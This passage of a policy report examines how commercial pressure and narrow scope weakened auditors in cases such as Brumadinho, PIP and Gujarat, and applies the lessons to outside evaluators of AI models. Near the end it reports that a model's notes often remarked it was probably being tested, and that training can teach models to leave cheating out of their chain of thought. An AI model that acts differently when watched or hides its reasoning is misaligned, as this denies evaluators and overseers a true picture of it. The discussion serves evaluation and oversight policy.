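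The factory needed the certificate to reassure foreign buyers, and a certifier that refused too many factories would lose business. But no evidence as direct as the record of Andersen's meeting has emerged that RINA's inspectors knew of the danger and passed the factory to keep a customer. It is at least as likely that they inspected carelessly, perhaps after the factory had prepared for the visit. Publishing the audit report would help outsiders decide between these explanations, and the complainants asked for that, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Complaint filed against Italian auditor for ignoring fatal flaws in garment factory*.

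The complaint went to mediation under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, which courts cannot enforce. Clean Clothes Campaign, a party to the dispute, reports in *Faulty Pakistan factory audit* that RINA refused to sign the proposed agreement, which would have given families payments and required the company to improve its audits. The case shows that mediation gives victims little leverage over an auditor that declines to settle.

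The problem of narrow scope is easier to see at Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka that collapsed on 24 April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people. At least two of the clothing factories inside had been audited, one by the German inspection company TÜV Rheinland and another by the French firm Bureau Veritas. These were social audits, which look at matters such as wages, working hours and child labour, and they did not test whether the building was structurally sound.

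The owner had added upper floors without proper permission. Cracks appeared the day before the collapse, and an engineer who saw them said the building was unsafe. Managers ordered the factory workers back in the next morning. An honest, highly competent social auditor could have passed both factories, regardless of who was paying. Someone needed to send a structural engineer, and after the collapse clothing brands agreed to do that across Bangladesh.

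Survivors and relatives sued Bureau Veritas and the Canadian retailer Loblaw in Ontario. A judge dismissed the claim in 2017, partly because Bureau Veritas had undertaken only a limited audit that did not cover the building's structure. An appeal failed in 2018, and Canada's Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2019. A narrow contract can therefore leave workers in danger while protecting the auditor in court.

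### PIP: a client that hid the evidence

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received its implants before they came off the market in 2010, according to FDAnews. PIP had hired TÜV Rheinland as its notified body to assess whether its production met European rules.

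TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, so PIP's staff could remove the industrial silicone and prepare false paperwork before the inspectors arrived. In that period, TÜV Rheinland never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures.

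Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reports that TÜV Rheinland maintains its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants. The EU's Court of Justice largely agreed about the scope of that job in 2017. CMS's *PIP-case* (2017) explains that under the rules of the time, notified bodies such as TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. They did have to act on evidence that a device might not comply. The court left national courts to decide when a notified body must pay damages, which Taylor Wessing (2017) expected to create more uncertainty.

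National courts have since disagreed. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV Rheinland in 2015, but in 2021 the same court ruled against it in a case brought by more than 13,000 women. The judges found an "obvious discrepancy" between the amount of gel PIP had bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants it had made, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). Comparing the two figures could have shown that PIP was using something else. CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision* notes that a certifier in France cannot use its client's fraud as a defence if a thorough inspection could have exposed it.

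Later in 2021, a Paris appeal court dismissed many other claims, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021). Both sides appealed, and France's highest court issued four decisions in May 2023. In Germany, the last claim failed in November 2023, after more than 240 decisions in the company's favour. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) cites these decisions as confirmation that a notified body could not have detected the fraud. The German rulings are significant evidence, but the courts applied the legal duties of the time, and an auditor can meet those duties and still do a poor audit.

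None of these rulings depends on TÜV Rheinland having known about the industrial silicone. PIP chose and paid its inspector, and a notified body that insisted on surprise visits might have lost customers to one that did not, so incentives may have helped keep the inspections lenient. But PIP's deception and the narrow scope of the inspections explain the failure better. A government inspector who announced visits and did not read the purchase records would also have missed the fraud. European law now requires surprise visits to makers of medical devices. AI evaluators have a similar weakness if the developer knows when they will test and supplies the model. They need a way to confirm that customers will get the same model.

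### Brumadinho: the auditor that signed after others refused

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding waste from an iron-ore mine collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil, killing 270 people. The mine belonged to Vale, one of the world's largest iron-ore producers. Four months before the collapse, a Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company separate from TÜV Rheinland, had certified the dam as stable, according to ECCHR's *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees* (2026).

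The main danger was liquefaction, in which wet solid waste suddenly flows like a liquid. TÜV SÜD's staff knew about it. In an email of 13 May 2018, quoted in BBC's *Brazil dam*, one of them wrote of the dam that "everything points that it won't pass". Engineers express a dam's safety margin as its strength divided by the load on it. TÜV SÜD's analysis gave 1.09, below the minimum of 1.3 that experts consulted by Vale had recommended. Investigators told the BBC that TÜV SÜD got around the shortfall by attaching conditions to the certificate, such as a ban on explosions nearby, although explosions are common in mining areas.

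TÜV SÜD had contracts worth €4 million with Vale at and around the site. Vale had dismissed two other companies, including the engineering firm Tractebel, after they refused to approve the dam. According to prosecutors cited in Engineering News' *Vale fired inspection firm that failed to certify dam*, Vale told Tractebel that it would no longer need its regular inspections because they differed over safety criteria. Makoto Namba, an engineer at TÜV SÜD, predicted in an email that Vale would ask whether the firm would sign even if the dam did not pass. After the collapse, he told police that he had felt pressured. Prosecutors accuse Vale of ruling its auditors by "retaliation and reward" (Rodrigues, 2020, *Vale–Tüv Süd collusion said to have caused tragedy in Brumadinho*).

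As with Andersen and Enron, the contracts were a trivial part of the whole company's business. They came to less than 0.2 per cent of TÜV SÜD's annual revenue of about €2.5 billion, and the company risked a reputation built over more than a century. But TÜV SÜD had bought the Brazilian business in 2013 to enter the local mining industry, and Vale was by far the most important customer to win there, so the local staff had much more reason to please it than their German owners did.

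The SEC (2022), the US financial regulator, alleged that Vale had manipulated safety audits and obtained fraudulent certificates since 2016. According to its complaint, excerpted by NYU Law, Vale used laboratory data it knew to be unreliable and hid important information from its auditors. The case ended in March 2023 with Vale paying $55.9 million. Police experts also faulted Vale, TÜV SÜD and the drilling company Fugro for ignoring international recommendations when drilling into the dam, Brasil de Fato reports. Another contractor had turned down the job because it disagreed with the method.

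TÜV SÜD answers that its declaration described the dam's condition at the time and came with a very comprehensive report. That defence is weaker because the report's calculations did not show an adequate margin. In March 2019 TÜV SÜD wrote to Vale that it could not confirm the stability of nine dams and that earlier calculations had used "optimistic choices of parameters". Visual checks could not make up for these calculations, because the dam showed no apparent signs of distress before it failed, according to Robertson, de Melo and colleagues (2019), in *Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure*. Of these six cases, Brumadinho offers the clearest evidence that an auditor knew of a serious fault and signed under commercial pressure.

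No court has yet decided whether TÜV SÜD or its employees are liable. In Brazil, hearings against 11 former Vale employees and four from TÜV SÜD began in February 2026 and will run until May 2027. The judge may then send the case to a jury (Agência Brasil, 2026). In April another court revived the case against Vale's former chief executive, Fabio Schvartsman (Agência Brasil, *Former Vale head faces retrial over Brumadinho tragedy*, 2026).

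More than 1,500 claimants are seeking about €600 million from TÜV SÜD in a Munich civil case over the Brumadinho dam collapse. The court will hear a technical expert and witnesses, including TÜV SÜD employees, according to the claimants' lawyers (Pogust Goodhead, 2026, *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich*). On 1 December 2026, the newspaper O Tempo reported that the engineers who certified the dam would testify in Munich (Nascimento, 2026, *Engenheiros que atestaram estabilidade de barragem da Vale em Brumadinho serão ouvidos*). Munich prosecutors expect to finish a separate criminal investigation by early 2027, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

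### Are famous failures a biased sample?

These cases are famous because they ended in disaster, so they cannot show how often auditors are lenient. Andersen audited more than 2,000 public companies, and few of those audits led to scandals. Hindsight also makes evidence look more damning than it was. Engineers probably write worried emails about many dams that never fail, but those emails don't become evidence in court.

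The bias can also make lenient audits seem rarer than they are, because most of them do no visible harm. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 inspectors each knowingly approve a dangerous dam, and one of those 50 dams collapses within ten years. The public would see one disaster and might conclude that one inspector in 1,000 was lenient, when the true figure was one in 20. TÜV SÜD's letter about nine dams suggests that this happens, since the company might never have re-examined the other dams if the one at Brumadinho had not collapsed.

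This objection applies less to the mortgage ratings. Moody's and S&P each rated more than 10,000 mortgage securities in 2006 and 2007, and the downgrade figures cover the whole market rather than a few notorious deals. Brumadinho also allows a comparison, since several firms looked at the same dam for the same client and some refused to sign. Some auditors do resist pressure from a client, but a client that can replace its auditor needs to find only one firm that will sign.

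After a disaster, prosecutors and legislators can seize emails and question witnesses, so outsiders learn what the auditor knew and what it feared losing, which is hard to find out any other way. These cases are therefore better evidence of how audits fail than of how often they fail. To estimate frequency, researchers need random samples of audits or experiments that vary the auditor's incentives.

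The table lists the pressure on each auditor alongside the other likely causes, since in some cases the evidence for commercial pressure is weak.

| Case | Pressure on the auditor | Other likely causes | What the approval left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | $52 million in fees for 2000, with hopes of $100 million a year | Accounting errors; a side agreement that Andersen says Enron concealed | The partners' private worries about Fastow's conflicts of interest |
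| Mortgage ratings | Banks paid the fees and could choose another agency | Poor models, too few staff, false loan data | Checks on whether the loan data were true |
| Ali Enterprises | The factory needed a certificate; no direct evidence that this swayed RINA | Careless inspection; conditions that may have changed after the visit | Whether people could escape on an ordinary working day |
| Rana Plaza | No clear evidence that payment affected the result | Narrow scope | The strength of the building |
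| PIP | The manufacturer chose and paid its inspector; no finding that the inspector knew of the fraud | Deception, announced visits, unread purchase records | Tests of the gel and the finished implants |
| Brumadinho | €4 million in contracts; Vale had dropped firms that refused to sign | Information that Vale allegedly concealed; poor drilling practice | Safety if anyone broke the conditions, for example by using explosives nearby |

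## Which repairs have made auditors more accurate?

Checking whether an auditor is accurate requires measuring the same thing again and comparing the results. This is expensive, so most research on audit reform relies on indirect signs, such as how many faults auditors report or how many borrowers later default. The clearest evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers had auditors' pollution measurements repeated and changed the terms on which some auditors worked.

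### A package of repairs in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, samples its wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The rules are strict on paper. Audit teams need technical degrees and must renew their certification every two years. No firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that files false reports can lose its certification.

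Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) write in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that these rules did little good. Auditors and plants told them a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200). Plants reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were paid too little to have taken all the samples.

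The experiment covered all 473 plants that the researchers judged to need such an audit in two industrial regions. For a random half of them, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

- Each plant had to accept an auditor whom the researchers had picked at random.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, and nothing from the plant.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeats are called backchecks.
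- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the worst quarter 35,000.

A backcheck rate of 20 per cent is enough to make habitual cheating risky. An auditor who invents results at ten plants, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of a backcheck, has only an 11 per cent chance of avoiding every backcheck.

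The other plants continued to hire and pay their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of these plants, without the auditors having known that this might happen. The backchecks found 56 per cent of readings within the legal limits, while the auditors had reported a figure 29 percentage points higher. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles from boilers, but the backchecks found that 59 per cent did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the backchecks. Auditors had apparently been making up readings low enough to pass but not so low that they would attract attention.

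The new terms reduced false reports of compliance by 81 per cent, from about 29 in every 100 readings to between five and six. Hiring better auditors does not explain the drop, because some firms worked in both groups at once and reported more violations under the new terms than under the old ones. Higher pay alone does not explain it either, because proper sampling raised an auditor's costs by about 26,000 rupees per audit, while the fee rose by only 21,000.

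Plants responded to the stricter audits by polluting less. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new terms than at comparison plants, a difference of about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. A few extreme readings in the comparison group inflate the estimate, and capping them reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

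The share of readings within the legal limits rose only slightly, and the increase could be due to chance. This is probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70 per cent of cases where its own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10 per cent of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

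Duflo and colleagues could not say how much each part of the package contributed, because the sample was too small to test the parts separately. They also doubt that some parts would work alone. A reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the backchecks if plants could still choose their auditors. If nobody checked the results, auditors could keep the higher fee without reporting more accurately.

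Two findings offer clues about the separate effects of accuracy pay and backchecks. Reported pollution jumped in the treated group when accuracy pay began, and auditors in the comparison group became more accurate after a backcheck. Neither finding comes from a randomised comparison, so other changes at the same time may explain them.

The researchers tentatively estimate the package's costs at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, based mostly on uncertain estimates of the harm that pollution does. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that backcheckers might eventually collude with auditors. About 30 per cent of plants in both groups filed no audit in the first year. Pollution is also unusually easy to check, since two competent teams with the same equipment should get similar results.

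### Random assignment alone in Italian towns

Italy has tried random assignment on a far larger scale. Towns used to choose the accountants who audited their budgets. Under a law passed in 2011, officials draw auditors at random from a regional list. Each town switched when its auditor's three-year term ran out, so researchers could compare towns that switched early with towns that switched later.

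The reform, which assigned auditors to towns at random, broke up some close relationships between auditors and the towns they audited. Before it, 57 per cent of auditors got a second term in the same town, 31 per cent lived in the town they audited, and 7 per cent shared a surname with a local politician. Afterwards, each figure was about 1 per cent or less. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) found that towns with a randomly drawn auditor repaid 9 per cent more debt and increased their budget surplus by 8 per cent, mainly by collecting property tax from people who had been avoiding it.

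But Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020) found in *Auditors' Conflict of Interest* that towns' reported finances got worse after the same reform. They take this as good news, because independent auditors may have stopped towns from hiding their problems. As a check, they looked at the first digits of the figures in each town's accounts, which follow a known pattern when nobody has tampered with them. The reform made no difference to this measure overall, but signs of tampering became less common in central and southern Italy.

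One of the two Italian studies found healthier budgets and the other found weaker ones, yet both present their result as a success. The studies used different comparison groups, which may explain some of the disagreement. These conflicting findings make the Italian evidence less convincing than the evidence from Gujarat. Nobody re-audited a random sample of towns, so it is unclear whether the new auditors were more accurate.

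Vannutelli found that the effect was larger where the previous auditor had been in a first term and could still be reappointed, which suggests that the prospect of reappointment had made auditors lenient. The effect was also larger where the new auditor lived at least an hour away. However, Vannutelli later reported that more expert auditors had larger effects, so a random draw could do harm if it replaced a biased expert with an impartial novice.

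The reform was also partly reversed in 2019, when large towns persuaded the government to let them choose the head of their audit committee again.

### When the payer changes

Credit ratings provide a rare case in which the payer changed and little else did. S&P charged investors for its bond ratings until July 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had made the same change four years earlier. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P's switch.

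While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average increase was about 20 per cent of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. Ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. A general change in S&P's methods would probably have affected other bonds too.

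Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that, after agencies began charging issuers, their ratings came to predict default better and sooner than those of agencies paid by investors. Perhaps S&P had been too harsh before, or issuers shared more information once they were customers. The two findings are compatible if charging issuers made the agency better informed but also more generous to its best customers. The rise in ratings was small compared with the collapse of mortgage ratings after 2007.

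Changing who pays for ratings can replace one bias with another. Investors aren't neutral either, because those who own a bond benefit when its rating goes up. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants biased their ratings towards their investor clients' positions. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors.

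### What nearly 17,000 factory audits found

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 social audits that one large auditing company carried out for clothing, toy and other brands at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. It compared audits of the same factory with each other, so lasting differences between factories could not distort the results.

An average audit found 6.5 violations. Auditors reported 8 per cent fewer when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand paid. The brand nearly always decided who would pay, so this gap is less likely to come from well-run factories volunteering to pay for their own audits. Auditors also reported 4 per cent fewer violations when someone on the team had inspected the factory before. The researchers allowed for the number of earlier visits, so improvement between audits does not fully explain this difference.

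Training helped auditors find more violations. Teams reported about one more violation per audit when their best-trained member had taken seven more courses, but a graduate degree made no significant difference. Teams with at least one woman reported more violations than all-male teams, possibly because female workers talked to them more openly.

Unannounced visits found only slightly more violations than announced ones, and the difference could be due to chance. Surprise visits probably help most when the client can hide the fault quickly, as PIP could by moving some containers. A factory may be unable to fix low wages or missing exits even with several weeks' notice.

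The study's main weakness is that nobody repeated the audits, so more violations could mean a more accurate auditor or a fussier one. The researchers also did not assign payers or teams at random. Even so, the result on payment is in the same direction as the rating study's, and the effect is again small. Paying the auditor from another source is unlikely to fix a bad audit system by itself.

### The rules Congress wrote after Enron

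The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars accountants from selling most kinds of consulting to listed companies they audit. It requires the lead audit partner to hand over to a colleague after five years, and members of the audit team to wait a year before taking a top finance job at the client. It also gives the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors. Nearly all listed companies in the United States had to follow these rules at about the same time, so researchers have no good comparison group and have mostly had to study each practice separately, in other data.

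Consulting seems less harmful than the Enron case suggests. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) tested whether companies that bought more services from their auditor were more likely to have to correct their accounts later. They found no significant link for financial computer systems or internal auditing. Companies that bought more tax advice had fewer corrections, perhaps because the auditor learned more about the business. Only companies that bought more miscellaneous services had more corrections. A company that expects trouble may also buy more advice, so these links don't prove that the services affected the number of corrections.

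The evidence for changing the partner is better. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) used Chinese data on the corrections auditors made to companies' accounts before publication. Outsiders can rarely see these corrections. Auditors made more of them in a partner's last year before a compulsory handover and in the new partner's first year. Partners may work more carefully when they know a colleague will soon review their files.

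Forcing companies to change the whole audit firm has a weaker record. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of it, as Duflo and colleagues note, but Congress did not adopt it. For a few years, South Korea required listed companies to change firms every six years. Kwon, Lim and Simnett (2014) found that audits under this rule took longer and cost more, with no significant improvement in quality. Gujarat limited auditors to three years with a client, but this did not keep them honest. Rotation ends a long relationship, but the client still chooses the next auditor, so a reputation for leniency still helps auditors win work.

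Studies of people who move from an audit firm to its client have had mixed results. Menon and Williams (2004) found that companies with a former audit partner among their officers or directors reported profits that looked more suspicious. Geiger, North and O'Connell (2005) compared finance executives hired from the company's auditor with those hired from elsewhere and found no such difference. Both studies examined only the moves, so they don't show whether a one-year wait before moving helps.

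Letting independent directors choose the auditor may change little if they rely on management's advice. Fiolleau, Hoang and colleagues (2013) followed one large company as it chose a new auditor and found that its managers still had most of the influence. This is only one case, but competing audit firms everywhere have the same reason to please the managers they will work with.

### Inspecting the auditors

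Sarbanes-Oxley also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body under the SEC that inspects audit firms. It inspects firms with at least 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors select some of each firm's audits and check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. An audit can fail this test even if the client's accounts were correct. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI auditors.

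The best evidence that these inspections work comes from outside the United States. The PCAOB also oversees foreign firms that audit companies listed in New York, but for years some governments, including China's, refused to let its inspectors in. Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulated profits. All three results suggest that inspections improve audits, but the measures are indirect, and countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways.

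In the United States, audit inspection results have improved so fast that they are hard to believe. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26 per cent of the audits they examined at the four largest firms in 2022 and 2023, 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025. At Ernst & Young, the rate fell from 37 per cent to 5 per cent in two years. George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, discusses these figures in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) and puts the odds that chance explains the latest drop at one in 14,000. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate in 2025 would have been between 14 and 17 per cent.

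The firms may have improved, or the inspectors may have become more lenient. Kramer suspects leniency but admits he is speculating. Firms can challenge a draft report before publication, and the law keeps those challenges secret, so outsiders cannot see whether anyone removed findings. A year earlier, the PCAOB had published a study explaining the improvement, but this time it did not.

Changes at the PCAOB give Kramer's suspicion some support. The SEC has removed four of the PCAOB's five board members, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*, and the board's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired Ernst & Young auditor. The PCAOB's 2026 budget is $362.1 million, down 9.4 per cent, and cuts staff from 864 to 817, according to its *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*. Gunderson Dettmer's *'A New Day at the PCAOB'* reports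 that the budget was cut by $6 million for inspections and $4 million for enforcement. The 2027 budget is lower again, at $350 million, according to Umesh's *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (2026).

In June 2026 Logothetis outlined an overhaul of the PCAOB's inspection programme (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). In August the PCAOB planned to close its office representing investors (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). It has also proposed dropping a 2024 rule that would require the largest audit firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*).

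A government that wants lighter regulation can weaken an inspectorate without repealing any law, by replacing its leaders and cutting its budget. The public may not notice for years, because inspection reports would be clean whether the inspectorate had become lenient or auditors had greatly improved.

### Rating agencies: assignment and lawsuits

In May 2010 the US Senate voted for a proposal similar to the first part of the Gujarat package. Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker proposed a board, under the SEC, that would assign a rating agency to give each new mortgage security or similar product its first rating. This would have stopped banks from hiring whichever agency they expected to be generous. The final Dodd-Frank Act required the SEC to study the idea first. The SEC published its study in 2012 but never introduced the system, so nobody knows how it would have performed.

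Critics of the proposal argued that an agency with guaranteed work would have less reason to be accurate. That worry is reasonable if work is assigned without any reward for accuracy. Gujarat addressed it by paying accurate auditors more, and a rating board could similarly have given more work to agencies whose past ratings proved accurate.

A smaller repair did take effect. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the rating agencies to agree to charge for their work up front, whether or not the bank liked the rating. This addresses inflated ratings but not auditor shopping.

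The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act made it easier for investors to sue credit rating agencies. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015) compared corporate bond ratings before and after the law and found that the agencies did not become more accurate. They gave lower ratings and more often warned of defaults that did not happen, and investors learned less from their downgrades. An auditor that can be sued for missing a fault but faces no penalty for false alarms likewise has good reason to fail borderline cases. Society may still prefer that when a missed fault could kill people.

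Lawsuits are also slow, which weakens them as a deterrent. The French appeal court ruled against TÜV Rheinland 11 years after officials discovered the PIP fraud. An auditor with few assets is deterred even less, because it can go bankrupt instead of paying.

### Published inspections in Bangladesh

After the Rana Plaza collapse, many clothing brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which Short and colleagues describe as a legally binding agreement to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on safer factories. The Accord covered about 1,600 factories. It sent its own engineers to check structures, wiring and fire safety, which the earlier social audits had missed, and it published each factory's results and repair schedule. Brands had to help make the repairs affordable and stop buying from factories that refused to carry them out.

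Trade unions could take a brand to binding arbitration if it broke its promises. They did so twice, and both brands settled, one for $2.3 million. The mediation over the Ali Enterprises fire was not binding.

By 2018 the Accord reported that factories had fixed about 85 per cent of the hazards found in its first inspections. That is a large improvement in physical safety, but the figure is self-reported and has no comparison group. Factories were also under pressure from the government and from customers outside the Accord. The agreement changed who inspected, what they looked for, who saw the results and who paid for repairs, so no one can tell which change mattered most.

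### Ranking the repairs

The repairs below are ranked by how strong the evidence is that they make audits more accurate, with more weight given to randomised tests and independent repeat measurements. A repair often ranks low because nobody has tested it well, and it may still be worth having if it is cheap.

| Rank | Repair | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random assignment, central payment, backchecks and accuracy pay together | Randomised experiment in Gujarat, with 81 per cent fewer false reports of compliance | One industry over two years; separate effects unknown |
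| 2 | Regular inspections or backchecks of auditors | Lamoreaux's comparison of foreign audit firms; better accuracy after backchecks in Gujarat | Mostly indirect measures; inspectors can become lenient |
| 3 | Random assignment alone | Italian reform that almost ended reappointments | Studies disagree on whether reported finances improved |
| 4 | Payment by someone other than the auditee | S&P's switch in 1974; 8 per cent more violations reported when brands paid | Small effects; the new payer may have its own bias |
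| 5 | New individual auditors and better training | Factory audits; partner handovers in China | Small effects in the factory audits, which nobody repeated |
| 6 | Published inspections with binding enforcement | Repairs under the Bangladesh Accord | No comparison group; measures repairs more than accuracy |
| 7 | Limits on consulting | Mixed links between fees and later corrections | Some services may help the auditor |
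| 8 | Cooling-off periods and appointment by independent directors | Conflicting studies of job moves; one company's choice of auditor | Hardly any direct tests |
| 9 | Compulsory change of audit firm | No significant gain in South Korea | Higher costs; the client still chooses the next firm |
| 10 | Easier lawsuits | Rating agencies became more pessimistic but no more accurate | May work better where failures are easy to trace |

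## What happens when an evaluator needs the developer's permission to test?

An evaluator that charges nothing, such as METR or a government institute, may still be lenient to protect its future access, much as a paid auditor may be to protect future profit. If it is strict, the developer may invite someone else next time, or nobody.

Beth Barnes, METR's founder, has conceded that the organisation is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". One example is the free access to models that several developers give METR for general research, even when it is not evaluating them.

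Good intentions may even add to this pressure. An evaluator that believes its work could prevent a catastrophe has a strong reason to keep its access until a more dangerous model arrives, so it may decide that criticizing the current model harshly is not worth the risk of losing access. A commercial auditor might feel guilty about that choice, but a non-profit could easily see it as responsible.

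### From invitation to publication

The developer first decides whom to invite, and taking part is voluntary. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models, sometimes mention outside evaluators without naming them. Readers then cannot ask the evaluator whether the summary of its work is fair, or notice if the developer drops that evaluator the following year.

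The developer also chooses which version of the model to share. Evaluators need a version without the filters that block dangerous requests if they want to learn what the model is capable of, and the version customers will get if they want to learn what a criminal could do with it. Developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before release, so evaluators may test an unfinished one.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes testing periods that range from less than a week to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Apollo received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before its February 2026 release, according to Anthropic's system card. The model's outputs often included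 remarks that it was probably being tested. Apollo judged that working around this would take much more time than it had, and declined to give a formal assessment.

A short testing period makes rare faults easy to miss. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one run out of 200, and an evaluator can complete 40 runs a day. The chance that the evaluator has never seen the fault is 37 per cent after five days and 2 per cent after 20. These figures assume that the testers recognise the behaviour when it occurs and that the model behaves the same way under test as elsewhere.

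Evaluators need some information that they can't get from the model's answers. Many tests rely on reading a model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before answering. If the developer penalised the model during training for writing about cheating, the notes may look innocent because the model has learned to leave such thoughts out. METR therefore asks developers to complete a checklist about this kind of training and any known reason why test results might mislead. The answers usually stay confidential.

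Developers that share more information tend to want more control over what evaluators publish. In its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text because METR had received sensitive information. METR added that no other report on its website had required such approval. It has since accepted developer review for its most detailed work with Anthropic and OpenAI.

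Finally, the developer decides whether to invite the evaluator back. It does not have to give a reason, so an evaluator that is not invited back may not know whether its last report was the cause. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) proposes regular assessments of each company as a whole, which METR would combine into a public report on the industry. This may weaken the threat of exclusion, because readers would notice if a developer refused to take part.

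### Who takes developers' money

METR accepts no payment from AI companies. Taxpayers fund the UK institute's evaluations, although OpenAI has contributed to a separate research fund that the institute set up. Apollo does paid work for AI companies, so those companies can pressure it through fees as well as access.

Free use of models is worth a lot of money too. METR estimates that it spent about $400,000 of OpenAI's credits in six days of work in the summer of 2026, nearly as much as AVERI budgets for one employee for a year. Without the credits, METR would have had to spend donations or run far fewer analyses.

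Refusing developers' fees still helps, because an evaluator with its own income can turn down a job with bad terms and keep paying its staff if a developer withdraws access.

### FrontierMath and its undisclosed funder

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, released FrontierMath, a set of several hundred original mathematics problems, in November 2024. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2 per cent of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25 per cent. Epoch disclosed the same day that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath.

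Many of the mathematicians who had written the problems did not know that OpenAI was involved. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, with only a verbal agreement not to train its models on them. Epoch said its contract had barred it from revealing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3. Tamay Besiroglu, then its associate director, called the lack of transparency a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder.

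There is no good evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems or that Epoch made them easier. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3 and published a score of about 10 per cent, far below OpenAI's figure. Epoch offered innocent explanations for the difference, including that OpenAI had used more computing power and a different subset of the problems. Still, an organisation that wanted to flatter its funder would have had little reason to publish the lower score.

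The contract did harm by hiding the conflict of interest. For six weeks, readers judged FrontierMath without knowing that OpenAI, whose models it would be used to rank, had paid for it. Some contributors might have refused to write problems for OpenAI had they known.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has published several reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own initiative. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers the first, on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The review took about ten weeks and is the best evidence so far of what an evaluator can achieve when the developer cooperates.

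Anthropic at first answered on METR's checklist that it had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought during training. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An evaluator that could only query the model would probably never have discovered this.

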